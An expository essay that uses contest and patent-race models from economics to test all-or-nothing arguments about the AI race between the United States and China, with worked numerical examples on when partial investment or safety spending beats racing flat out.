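# All-or-nothing arguments about technology races, and when partial investment is rational

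## What an all-or-nothing race argument claims and what would make it true

A technology race is a competition in which several firms or states pursue the same invention or capability, and whoever gets there first expects to gain much more than the rest. Examples include patent races between drug companies, the Cold War race to the Moon, and the present competition over artificial intelligence. People often make an all-or-nothing argument about such races, which is that a competitor's only sensible options are to do everything it can to win or to stay out. Economists and game theorists have modelled races and contests for decades, and many of their models include a third option, spending something but well short of everything. Whether that option is better than the other two depends on things a competitor can at least try to estimate, such as how much difference extra spending makes and what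 the loser still gets.

### The argument in the AI debate

President Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on his own company and its rivals to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed. Two days later, reporters asked Trump about a slowdown. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He also said "we can put guardrails", so his position was not entirely all-or-nothing.

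In that line, Trump claims only that the prize is large and that the winner takes it. A conclusion about spending also requires a claim about time. The Washington Examiner's *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* makes one: "Falling behind may mean never catching up." The article also claims that every American delay pushes China further ahead and that American dominance, once lost, will not return "in our lifetimes".

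The idea predates the 2026 debate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set it out at length in 2024 in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argues that AGI would automate research, including military research, and compress a century of weapons development into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological lead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be as decisive, and that a lead of a few months could be too if progress is fast enough.

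Yet Aschenbrenner doesn't draw the all-or-nothing conclusion about safety. He wants the United States to build a healthy lead partly so that it can "cash in" some of it, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment or by moving a large share of its computing power to safety research. He also warns against counting China out, noting that Google looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious competitor again a year and a half later. Yet the same chapter describes a lead that rivals can never close. Both can be true if gaps close easily now and stop closing once AI does the research, but that is a specific forecast about AI and doesn't follow from the fact that there is a race.

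### Three claims that get run together

One claim is that a laggard, meaning a competitor that is behind or that pays more for the same progress, should quit. This follows from the premise that a lost lead is gone for good, because a competitor that can't regain the lead should save its money. Few people who use the premise accept that consequence, and hardly anyone in Washington says it about the United States. Leavy (2026), for example, advises a laggard to keep going. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, he writes that China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and he thinks the United States would make a strategic error by holding its own open models back.

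Another claim is that a competitor should spend without limit. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer describes Wang and like-minded executives as believing that America must win "at all costs".

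The last claim is that a competitor should spend nothing on safety, because anything that slows it down lets someone else win the race. Leavy comes close to this in calling slowing down "painful self-sabotage". Amodei's plan would put independent evaluators inside AI companies and require tests before each release. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar-sounding argument that there can be no moratorium on AI development without losing the edge to China, as reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times by Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. A moratorium would stop development entirely, whereas Amodei was asking for pacing, which means developing AI below the fastest possible speed without stopping. An argument against a moratorium therefore doesn't automatically apply to pacing.

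A government could go all in on AI spending without going all in on speed. For example, it could put every dollar it has into AI and use a third of the money to make the systems safe.

### Payoffs and the marginal test

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It gives each competitor a payoff, a number for how good an outcome is from that competitor's point of view. In the simplest model of a race,

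payoff = prize × chance of winning − cost.

The prize here is the difference between what the winner and the loser get, which economists call the prize spread. If first place is worth 100 and second place 60, the prize is 40. Effort is the money, staff, computing power and anything else a competitor uses to raise its chance of winning, and cost is whatever it gives up to make that effort.

Finding the best level of effort means comparing the cost of one more unit with its expected benefit. That benefit is the small increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the prize.

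- If even the first unit adds less than it costs, quit.
- If the first unit is worth buying but the last affordable one isn't, invest in part, and stop where the next unit would add exactly what it costs.
- If the last affordable unit still adds more than it costs, go all in.

Deciding on each unit of effort separately works when each unit helps less than the one before it. If the first units do nothing and a later one produces all the benefit, one has to compare whole plans instead.

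Suppose a rival spends 50 whatever happens, and that a competitor spending x wins with probability x/(x + 50). Matching the rival's 50 then gives an even chance. With a prize of V, each extra unit of effort adds V × 50/(x + 50)² to the expected winnings. Setting that equal to the unit's cost of 1 gives a best effort of √(50V) − 50, or zero if that number is negative. With a budget of 100, the results are these:

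| Prize | Best effort | Chance of winning | Payoff at best effort | Payoff from spending all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 0 | −73 |
| 100 | 21 | 29% | 9 | −33 |
| 300 | 72 | 59% | 105 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 67% | 567 | 567 |

With a prize of 40, the first unit of effort adds only 0.8, so the competitor should quit. With a prize of 100, spending about 21 gains 9, which is better than quitting, which gives 0, or going all in, which loses 33. This is true even though the competitor will probably lose the race. Partial investment is best for every prize between 50 and 450. Near the top of that range, going all in is only slightly worse than the best choice, as the row for 300 shows, so someone who is unsure about the numbers might reasonably lean toward spending more.

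A prize of 1,000 justifies spending the whole budget, but not spending without limit. A competitor with a bigger budget should stop at about 174. The best amount to spend grows roughly with the square root of the prize, so quadrupling the prize to 4,000 raises that figure only to about 397.

Suppose the competitor is behind and pays 2 for each unit of effort instead of 1. With a prize of 100, it should now quit, whereas at the normal cost it would have spent 21. With a prize of 1,000, it should still spend its whole budget of 100, even though that now buys only 50 units of effort and an even chance of winning. Being behind lowers the return on effort, but the prize determines how far behind a competitor can be before it should quit.

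Real rivals adjust their spending to each other's instead of always spending 50. A competitor's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the others do, and in an equilibrium everyone's choice is a best response to everyone else's. If both competitors have normal costs and value the prize at 100, each spends 25 in equilibrium. The best response to a rival who spends 25 is to spend 25 too. If the rival spends 50, the best response is to spend 21, and if the rival spends 100, it is to quit.

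A dominant strategy is a choice that is best no matter what the others do, and this example has none. People who say a country must race no matter what its rivals do are claiming that racing is a dominant strategy. If racing is dominant for both sides, but both would be better off if both held back, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If each side would rather hold back when the other does, but race when the other races, the game is a stag hunt. Restraint can last in a stag hunt if each side trusts the other to keep to it.

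### High stakes and safety spending

People who say "at all costs" have in mind a case like the row for 1,000, and they may well be right about total spending. But the claim about safety doesn't follow from that, because it depends on a different calculation.

The competitor with a budget of 100 wins two times in three if it spends everything on speed. Suppose that a technology built this quickly turns out to be safe 60% of the time, and that an unsafe one destroys the value of winning. The competitor then has a 40% chance of winning with a safe technology. If it moves 20 units from speed to safety, its chance of finishing first drops to about 62%. But if the safety work raises the chance that the technology is safe to 80%, its chance of winning with a safe technology rises to 49%. The 20 units are better spent on safety if they raise the chance of a safe technology above 65%.

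The size of the prize doesn't change the best way to divide the budget between speed and safety, because a larger prize makes speed and a safe win more valuable in the same proportion. High stakes alone therefore don't justify dropping safety, although they can justify spending the maximum.

The case for speed also depends on how bad a defeat would be compared with a disaster. The example treats them as equally bad, but the worse someone thinks defeat would be by comparison, the more danger they should accept to avoid it. I suspect much of the AI debate is about this comparison, even when the people in it talk about how high the stakes are.

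### What has to be true

For an all-or-nothing conclusion to hold, some of the following premises have to be true, and different conclusions need different ones.

- Effort is decisive. In the example, raising effort from 21 to 100 took the chance of winning from 29% to 67%, a gradual return that leaves room for partial investment. If the bigger spender always won, spending 49 against a rival's 50 would be a pure waste. Even then the right answer would be 51 and not the whole budget, as long as the rival stayed at 50.
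- The gap cannot be closed later. This premise carries most of the weight in the Washington Examiner's article, and it supports both spending heavily before losing a lead and quitting afterwards.
- There is a threshold, a level of effort below which spending achieves little or nothing. Aschenbrenner expects training clusters that cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts of power. If nothing smaller would do, a country that could afford only half of one might as well not start.
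- Second place is worthless. Trump's remark implies this, and so does Aschenbrenner's prediction that those who have superintelligence will completely dominate those who don't. The more the loser keeps, the smaller the prize spread and the weaker the case for going all in.
- The danger does not depend on one's own speed. If the technology is equally risky however fast a competitor builds it, slowing down gives up ground and buys no safety. Aschenbrenner rejects this premise: he thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety and a two-year lead might.
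- Rivals ignore restraint. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Qi quotes, puts it flatly: "No company will actually slow down." Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, also thinks that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, takes a more hopeful view in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), on the condition that the United States gets serious about securing Chinese restraint in return. If rivals do respond to restraint, slowing down costs less ground than it would against a rival that never changes its pace.

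## Estimating how extra effort changes the chance of winning

The formula x/(x + 50) in the example above is a contest success function, which turns the competitors' efforts into each one's chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a more general version in 1980 to study people who spend money to win favours from government. In a Tullock contest, a competitor's chance of winning is its effort raised to a power r, divided by the sum of everyone's efforts raised to the same power. If two competitors spend x and y, the one spending x wins with probability

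xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ).

The exponent r measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. At r = 0, effort makes no difference. At r = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort is one ticket. As r grows, the competitor that puts in more effort becomes more likely to win. *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests* (Wang, 2010) interprets r as approximately the percentage by which 1% more effort raises the odds of winning, where the odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A competitor that puts in twice as much effort as its only rival therefore wins 67% of the time at r = 1, 80% at r = 2 and 89% at r = 3.

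Economists use this formula partly because it is easy to work with. A theoretical reason, which Wang takes from the economist Stergios Skaperdas, is that no other continuous formula satisfies a certain short list of conditions. One condition is that only the ratio of efforts matters, so nobody's chances change if everyone doubles their spending. That seems reasonable when someone is sure to win, but less so when everyone might fail to build the technology.

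### Two competitors with unequal prizes

Suppose the leader values the prize at V and the laggard values it at a smaller amount, W. A lower value can also represent a higher cost of effort. A competitor that values the prize at 100 and pays 2 per unit of effort makes the same choices as one that values it at 50 and pays 1.

Let p be the leader's chance of winning. One more unit of effort raises that chance by about r × p(1 − p)/x, and the leader should keep spending until V times this amount equals the unit's cost of 1. The laggard does the same calculation with W. In equilibrium,

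x = r × V × p(1 − p) and y = r × W × p(1 − p).

These two expressions differ only in V and W, so the competitors' efforts have the same ratio as their values. The leader's chance of winning is therefore Vʳ/(Vʳ + Wʳ), and substituting this into the two expressions gives the efforts.

If winning is worth 100 to the leader and 50 to the laggard, and r = 1, the leader spends 22.2 and the laggard spends 11.1. The laggard's one-in-three chance of winning is worth 16.7, so it nets 5.6, while the leader nets 44.4. Partial investment is the right choice for the laggard even though its rival spends twice as much.

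In the earlier example, a competitor with a prize of 40 did best to quit against a rival that spent 50 no matter what. Here the leader spends only 22.2 because it faces weak opposition. When r is 1 or less, a laggard with a single rival should never quit, however little it values the prize. If it values the prize at 10 and its rival values it at 100, it should spend 0.8, which gives it a one-in-eleven chance of winning and an expected net gain of a little under 0.1. Almost any fixed cost of taking part would wipe out a gain that small.

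These results assume both sides choose at the same time. If the leader could commit first at r = 1, it would do best to spend 50. The laggard's first unit of effort would then be worth no more than it cost, so the laggard would quit, and the leader would net 50 instead of 44.4. A leader that can credibly announce a large budget may therefore drive out a laggard that would otherwise stay in.

### Where steady investment breaks down

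When r is above 1, the success function can be S-shaped, with the first units of effort adding less to the chance of winning than later ones. A level of spending can then pass the marginal test, because it is better than slightly more or slightly less, and still be worse than spending nothing. The laggard therefore also has to compare the plan's total expected payoff with the payoff from quitting.

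If the laggard spends the amount that passes the marginal test, its payoff is W(1 − p)(1 − rp), which is positive only if its chance of winning, 1 − p, is greater than 1 − 1/r. With values of 100 and 50 and r = 1.2, the laggard needs a chance above 17% and has 30%, so it should invest. At r = 1.5, it needs more than 33% but would have only 26%. The required and actual chances are equal at r of about 1.38, where the laggard spends 13.9, wins 28% of the time and breaks even.

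*Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) gives the cutoff as r = 1 + ωʳ, where ω is the laggard's value divided by the leader's. Competitors with equal values can both invest steadily up to r = 2. If the laggard's value is a tenth of the leader's, the cutoff is only about 1.08. So a contest can be too decisive for a weak laggard to invest steadily, but not for a stronger one.

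Even above the cutoff, the laggard sometimes competes. If the leader knew that the laggard had quit, it would cut its own spending to almost nothing, and a modest effort by the laggard would then be well worth making. Wang found an equilibrium in which the leader spends a fixed amount and the laggard uses what economists call a mixed strategy, choosing randomly between spending nothing and spending a fixed positive amount. At r = 1.5, the leader spends 26.5, and the laggard competes 79% of the time, spending 16.7 when it does. The laggard doesn't have to choose literally at random for the idea to apply, as long as the leader can't tell beforehand whether it will compete.

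Wang could not rule out other equilibria in this range. Ewerhart later proved in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests* (2017) that the equilibrium is unique for every r up to 2.

If r is above 2 for everyone, no equilibrium with steady spending exists, even between equals. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) contains a short proof for any number of competitors. In such an equilibrium, each active competitor must have at least a 1 − 1/r chance of winning. That is more than half when r is above 2, so at most one competitor can be active. But a lone active competitor would always gain by spending a little less. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, showed that a wide class of contests still has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, with the same payoffs as a contest in which the highest effort always wins. Sahm reports that every equilibrium between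 two unequal competitors has these payoffs when r is above 2.

The table shows how the laggard's position changes with r when the leader values the prize at 100 and the laggard values it at 50.

| r | Chance of winning for a competitor that spends twice as much as its rival | How often the laggard takes part | Laggard's average effort when it does | Laggard's overall chance of winning | Laggard's payoff |
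| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 59% | always | 6.1 | 41% | 14.6 |
| 1 | 67% | always | 11.1 | 33% | 5.6 |
| 1.38 | 72% | always | 13.9 | 28% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 79% | 16.7 | 26% | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 25 | 25% | 0 |
| Highest effort always wins | 100% | 50% | 25 | 25% | 0 |

The laggard spends more per attempt as r rises, even while its payoff falls to zero. Higher spending by a laggard therefore does not mean that its prospects have improved. The two sides' combined average spending peaks at about 42 at the cutoff, then drops to 37.5 at r = 2 because the laggard stays out more often.

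### When the highest effort always wins

In an all-pay auction, the contestant who makes the most effort always wins, and no one, win or lose, gets their effort back. Economists have used it to model lobbying, competition for monopolies and research races.

Both sides in such a contest need to be unpredictable. If the laggard knew that the leader would spend 30, it would spend 31 and win, but if the leader knew that, it would spend 32. When the prize is worth 100 to the leader and 50 to the laggard, the leader in equilibrium spends a random amount between 0 and 50, with every amount equally likely. The laggard stays out half the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range.

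This is an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing how much it spends. If the laggard spends 20, it beats the leader 40% of the time, and that chance is worth exactly 20 to it. For any other amount up to 50, its chance of winning is also worth exactly what it spends, so it nets zero on average. If the leader spends 20, it wins 70% of the time and nets 50 on average, and any other amount in that range also nets it 50. Overall, the laggard wins a quarter of the time.

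The payoffs follow from a general result proved in *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008). The leader can guarantee a win by spending slightly more than the laggard could afford to spend on the prize. Here that costs 50 and leaves the leader with 50. Siegel showed that in equilibrium the leader can't expect more than this and the laggard can't expect more than zero. With one prize, exactly one competitor has a positive expected payoff, except in special cases such as exact ties in strength. If two competitors both value the prize at 100, each spends 50 on average and neither expects to gain anything. At r = 1, each would spend 25 and expect to net 25.

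Even in this contest, the laggard has no reason to go all in. It would lose money by spending more than 50, and its average payoff is the same whether it spends 5, 45 or nothing.

### Quitting when there are several rivals

A laggard that should invest against one rival may have to quit against two. Suppose r = 1 and two competitors each value the prize at 100. If no one else is in the race, each spends 25. A third competitor's first unit of effort would give it about a one-in-fifty chance of winning, which is worth the cost of 1 only if it values the prize at more than 50. The laggard that values the prize at 50 netted 5.6 against a single leader, but it should stay out once a second leader enters.

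*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives the general rule for three competitors at r = 1. A competitor stays out if its ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to the value of the prize is greater than the sum of the other two competitors' ratios. A laggard with a value just above the cutoff gains little by entering. With a value of 60, it should spend about 5, which gives it a 9% chance of winning and an expected net gain of 0.5.

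The cutoff rises with the number of rivals. If each rival values the prize at 100, a laggard must value it at more than 67 to compete against three rivals, and more than 90 to compete against ten. Adding competitors also lowers the highest level of decisiveness, r, at which they can all invest steadily. For equal competitors, that limit is 1.5 with three and about 1.11 with ten.

In an all-pay auction, the third competitor can be quite close to the others and still have no reason to enter. If three competitors value the prize at 100, 90 and 80, Siegel's results imply that the one who values it at 80 stays out. At r = 1, the same competitor would spend about 15 and win about a quarter of the time. Siegel also found that a weaker competitor may still take part if it can reach a low level of performance with less spending than the others, for example because of its reputation or earlier investments.

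### Head starts

A competitor can also be behind because its rival has already done some of the work. *Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel, 2011) models this by adding a fixed, free amount to the leader's effort. Suppose both competitors value the prize at 100, the highest total wins, and the leader has a head start of 30. The laggard can't win with an effort below 30. In equilibrium, each competitor spends nothing 30% of the time. Otherwise, the laggard spends a random amount between 30 and 100, and the leader spends a random amount up to 70.

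The laggard still wins 45.5% of the time, but it spends 45.5 on average and so nets zero. The leader spends 24.5 on average and nets 30, equal to its head start. If the head start is 100, overtaking the leader would cost at least as much as the prize is worth, so the laggard always stays out and the leader wins without spending anything more.

The same head start hurts the laggard much less at r = 1. If the leader's 30 counts as effort already made, the leader adds nothing, and the laggard does best to spend 24.8. It wins 45% of the time and nets 20.5, compared with 25 if they had started level. With a head start of 70, the laggard should still spend about 14 for a 16% chance of winning, whereas in the all-pay auction it would stay out 70% of the time. With a head start of 100, the laggard should quit in both models.

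So a laggard can't decide whether to quit from the size of the lead alone. It has to compare the cost of matching the lead with the value of the prize, and know how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. These calculations also treat the lead as fixed.

### Estimating decisiveness in a real race

In some contests, the organisers choose r. Wang gives the example of football, where organisers can choose between replays and penalty shootouts, and a replay gives the better team a greater advantage than a shootout does. In a technology race, r depends on the technology and on how research works, so a competitor has to estimate it.

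The most direct way to estimate r is to compare how much competitors spent in earlier races of the same kind with who won. Since r is the percentage change in the odds for each 1% change in effort, a researcher can plot the logarithm of the odds against the logarithm of the spending ratio and measure the slope. The simplest version is to collect races in which one side spent about twice as much as the other and count how often the bigger spender won. With values of 100 and 50, the laggard should invest steadily if the bigger spender won less than 72% of the time.

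There are rarely enough comparable races for a precise estimate. With 20 races and a true win rate near 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so it would be hard to tell r = 1 from r = 2. Spending also isn't random. A firm with unusually good researchers may both win more often and attract more money, which makes money look more decisive than it is. Head starts can make money look less decisive than it is. In Siegel's model with a head start of 30, the laggard spends almost twice as much as the leader on average and still loses more often. Someone who looked only at spending and results might conclude that effort lowers the chance of winning.

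It's better to use changes in spending unrelated to a competitor's technical prospects, such as a budget cut after an election or a sudden rise in the price of a vital input. If a competitor loses a third of its budget for such a reason and its chance of reaching the next milestone hardly changes, r is probably low.

Milestones provide more data than whole races do, but they can make a race look less decisive than it is. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes competitions that consist of a series of battles, such as the rivalry between Sony and JVC over home video, in which no single technological win settled the outcome. Suppose a race has five stages, r is 1 in each, and whoever wins three stages wins the race. A competitor that always spends twice as much as its rival wins each stage 67% of the time but the whole race 79% of the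 time, which is equivalent to an r of about 1.9 for the whole race. In practice competitors may change their spending after each stage, which makes the conversion less exact.

When there is no good record, one can ask people who know the technology how a laggard's chance of winning would change if it doubled its effort and its rivals changed nothing. If the laggard starts with a one-in-three chance, an answer of 41% means r = 0.5, 50% means r = 1, and 67% means r = 2. The answers will be guesses, but they are estimates of how extra effort changes the chance of winning, and repeating the calculation with several of them shows whether the decision changes.

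### Assuming an all-pay auction

People often assume without evidence that the strongest effort is sure to win, I think usually because they confuse a large prize for the winner with a reliable way of winning. In a lottery where one person wins and everyone else gets nothing, someone who buys twice as many tickets as anyone else can easily lose. Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins" has no bearing on whether the biggest spender will win.

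Alcalde and Dahm's result supports a reasonable argument on the other side, because it means the all-pay auction can be a good model even of a race that isn't perfectly predictable. With two competitors, r = 2 is enough to give the same average payoffs as the all-pay auction, though a competitor that spends twice as much still loses one time in five. If AI progress depended mainly and predictably on computing power, an AI race might well be that decisive. But anyone who argues this needs evidence about how computing power affects the chance of winning, not just a high estimate of the prize.

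Not all economic models of AI races use an all-pay auction. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose technologies grow more dangerous as they advance. In their leading example, a Tullock-type formula divides the continuing profits between the firms, so the one behind still receives a share. This shows that a serious model of the competition need not assume that the leading firm gets everything, though the modelling choice is not evidence that r is low in the real AI race.

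A laggard's loss from misjudging r depends on the direction of the error. If r is really 1, a laggard that values winning at 50 and quits in the belief that it is in an all-pay auction gives up an expected gain of 5.6. If it instead believes r is 1 and spends 11.1 in what is really an all-pay auction, its result depends on the leader. If the leader understands the contest and randomises between 0 and 50, the laggard wins 22% of the time and breaks even on average. If the leader makes the same mistake and spends 22.2, the laggard loses its whole 11.1, although it could have won by spending 23.

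## Judging whether a laggard can still catch up

A lead can grow or shrink during a race, which the calculations with head starts left out. Economists have studied such changes since the late 1970s with models of patent races, in which firms spend money every year until one makes a discovery and wins the patent. In some models a laggard should quit as soon as it falls behind, while in others it should outspend the leader. These models differ mainly in what they assume about past effort.

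### Races in which nobody is behind

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and Lee and Wilde's 1980 reformulation, which has the same title, present models in which past work makes no difference. Jennifer Reinganum's models of the early 1980s share this assumption. A firm's current spending determines its hazard rate, which is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. With a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, a firm should expect to wait five years for a discovery, whether it started yesterday or ten years ago.

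In what economists call a memoryless race, a firm that joins ten years late has the same chance of winning as its rival if it spends the same amount from then on, so the rival's earlier spending is no reason to stay out. A search through a huge number of chemical compounds is nearly memoryless if each compound is equally likely to work and researchers learn nothing from the failures.

### How a tiny lead can empty a race

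*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyzes a race between two firms in which a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends only on its experience, the total time it has spent on research. Research loses money at first because an inexperienced firm is unlikely to make the discovery, but it pays off later. Both firms learn at the same fixed pace, so the one that starts later stays behind for as long as the leader keeps working.

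Suppose the prize is 100 and research costs 10 a year. A firm has no chance of a discovery in its first three years and a hazard rate of 0.2 a year after that. The discount rate is 0.05, so a payoff a year away counts for about 5% less. A firm with no rival would net 6.6 on average. If two firms start together and neither quits, each loses an average of 8.7.

Now suppose one firm starts a month before the other. After about ten months, the leader has so little preparation left that it would profit from staying even if its rival stayed too. The laggard, still a month behind, would lose money by staying, so it quits. But the laggard can foresee this from the beginning, so it never starts, because it would be paying for months of research only to abandon it.

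Preemption means that a lead makes rivals drop out. Fudenberg and colleagues call the extreme form, in which an arbitrarily small lead is enough, epsilon-preemption. The laggard in the example would win 49% of the time if both firms stayed to the end, but it still quits because the race can't support two firms and the leader will always reach the point of no return first. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) reports a similar result for a race without luck, where the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

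A larger prize can keep a small lead from driving out a rival. With a prize of 150, each firm in the example would net about 10 even if both stayed to the end, so a laggard a month behind should stay. So anyone who argues that a small lead will drive out all rivals has to show that the prize is too small to support two competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the prize is enormous.

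The result also requires that neither firm can commit in advance. If the laggard could commit to staying in the race no matter what, the leader might quit instead. A government that has passed a ten-year budget, or staked its reputation on a project, may be closer to such a commitment than a firm that reviews its spending every quarter.

### A race with two stages

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leapfrogging from winning by luck. A laggard leapfrogs when it becomes the favourite, and it wins by luck when it makes the discovery while still behind. In their model, only the hope of leapfrogging keeps a laggard in a race that can't support two firms. Leapfrogging is possible, for example, when the research has more than one stage. A less experienced firm may happen to finish the first stage before its rival, and its chance of winning the patent then jumps above the rival's.

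Suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 0.05, and a firm in the second stage has a hazard rate of 0.2 at a cost of 5 a year. If both firms are in that stage, a year of research brings each of them an expected 20 for a cost of 5, a net gain of 15. The race ends at a combined rate of 0.4 a year, so each firm's position is worth

(0.2 × 100 − 5) / (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 33.3.

A laggard still in the first stage is working toward that 33.3, not the full 100. If its hazard rate is also 0.2, a year of research is worth 0.2 × 33.3, or 6.7, so it should stay only if its research costs less than 6.7 a year. At a cost of 5 a year, it nets 3.7 on average over the whole race, even though it will lose three times out of four. Staying is worthwhile at those odds because the laggard pays for research by the year, so if the leader wins quickly, the laggard stops spending early.

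If research costs 8 a year, the laggard should quit, but it was still right to enter. While both firms are in the first stage, each knows that whoever finishes it first will have the second stage to itself, a position worth 60. A year of first-stage research is therefore worth 12, and each firm expects to net 8.9. At any cost between 6.7 and 12 a year, a firm should join the race and leave as soon as its rival finishes the first stage ahead of it.

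These answers are all yes or no because the laggard can do research at only one intensity. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, let firms choose how much to spend, with diminishing returns. Suppose the laggard can spend any amount x a year in the first stage and gets a hazard rate of 0.1 × √x. Its payoff is then

(0.1√x × 33.3 − x) / (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.1√x),

which is highest when x is about 1.7. The laggard spends a third as much as the leader, wins 20% of the time and nets about 7. Even the firm whose programme costs 8 a year can profit if it can shrink the programme on the same square-root terms, as the last row of the table shows.

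| Laggard's research options in the first stage | Best spending a year | Chance of winning | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard rate of 0.2 for 5 a year, or nothing | 5 | 25% | 3.7 |
| Hazard rate of 0.2 for 8 a year, or nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Any amount x, for a hazard rate of 0.1√x | 1.7 | 20% | 7.0 |
| Any amount x, with 8 a year buying a hazard rate of 0.2 | 1.1 | 13% | 4.2 |

The square root also matters here because it makes the first small amount of spending so productive that quitting is never best. Like the fixed intensity, it is an assumption. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a firm also pays a fixed cost for every year it remains active, and a laggard quits if catching up is worth less than the lowest average cost of progress. In the third row of the table, a fixed cost above 2.8 a year in the first stage would make the laggard quit.

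Grossman and Shapiro found that a laggard that stays in the race always spends less than the leader, and that both speed up if the laggard draws level. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds the same pattern when luck affects each step, and in the laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), average effort was highest among tied players. The leader spends more partly because it is closer to the prize, while success brings the laggard only a tie and another costly contest. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, a firm that fell behind never increased its spending in response, though they constructed a special case in which it would.

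A laggard may also be able to catch up by buying a license. Suppose the leader licenses its first-stage result to the firm that would quit at a cost of 8 a year. The value of the leader's position falls from 60 to 33.3 and the laggard's rises from 0 to 33.3, so any fee between 26.7 and 33.3 leaves both better off. The gain comes from having two laboratories instead of one working on the second stage. It can disappear when firms choose their own speed, because rivals compete harder when they are level. Grossman and Shapiro found cases where the gain remains and others where it disappears.

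### Hidden progress, risky bets and deadlines

A laggard can also catch up if the leader doesn't notice in time. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm can take one step forward in each period or pay more than twice as much to take two, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. The first firm to complete a set number of steps wins the patent. If two firms finish in the same period, the patent goes to the one that has gone further, or is awarded at random with equal odds if they are tied.

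Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 20. The leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two. If the leader were sure that the laggard would quit, it would take one step, and the laggard could then pay 20 for an even chance at 100. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomize. The leader takes two steps 60% of the time, and the laggard quits 70% of the time and otherwise takes two steps. The laggard wins 6% of the time and breaks even on average. A laggard two or more steps behind always quits, even if the prize is larger.

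The gap that a laggard can close shrinks as the delay in observing rivals gets shorter, and with no delay the model returns to epsilon-preemption. Fudenberg and colleagues expect a laggard to make a profit, rather than just break even, if the discovery itself is uncertain enough and the delay is long enough.

Secrecy affects the leader as well. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models firms that can't see each other's breakthroughs and can keep improving an invention before they patent it. These firms stop too early because they fear that a rival is about to patent. Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted a version of the model to the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s and calculated that the best research period for society would have been 43% longer than the one firms chose. A leader that can't see its rivals may therefore patent an invention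 before developing it fully, which helps a laggard only if something worth winning remains.

Risky research offers a laggard another way to become the favourite. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a laggard that isn't too far behind stays in the race because it can make a risky move. If the outcome of that move becomes almost predictable in the model, the laggard again quits when the leader has even the smallest lead. A laggard that copies the leader's method step by step gives up this advantage, since it will probably make the same progress later.

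With a deadline, the decision to quit can depend on the date. In *Chasing Contests*, Chen and Liu (2025) studied a race in which the leader needs one more breakthrough and the laggard needs two before a fixed date. The laggard stops at a certain time if it hasn't made its first breakthrough by then, and otherwise works to the end. The same happens if the two-stage example has a deadline. A laggard that pays 5 a year for a hazard rate of 0.2 in the first stage should give up if it is still in that stage when about three years remain, because drawing level would then leave too little time to win.

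Chen and Liu assume a leader that procrastinates because it gives too much weight to immediate costs. When the leader learns of the laggard's first breakthrough, it stops procrastinating, which makes the breakthrough less valuable to the laggard. A laggard whose progress stays hidden therefore never stops earlier than one whose progress is public, and may continue longer.

### Discouragement and intermediate prizes

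In a race with several stages, an early loss can change how hard both sides try. Suppose a prize of 100 goes to the first competitor to win two stages, and r = 1 in each stage, so each side's chance of winning a stage equals its share of the total spending on it. Each side spends 16.4 on the first stage. The loser then spends 4.7 on the second, while the winner spends 14.1. If the laggard wins the second stage, each side spends 25 on the third.

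Economists call the drop in spending after an early loss the discouragement effect. Winning the second stage would only give the laggard an even chance in an expensive third, so it has much less to gain than the leader, which could win the race in the second. But quitting would be a mistake, because the laggard still has a one-in-eight chance of winning the race and expects to net 1.6.

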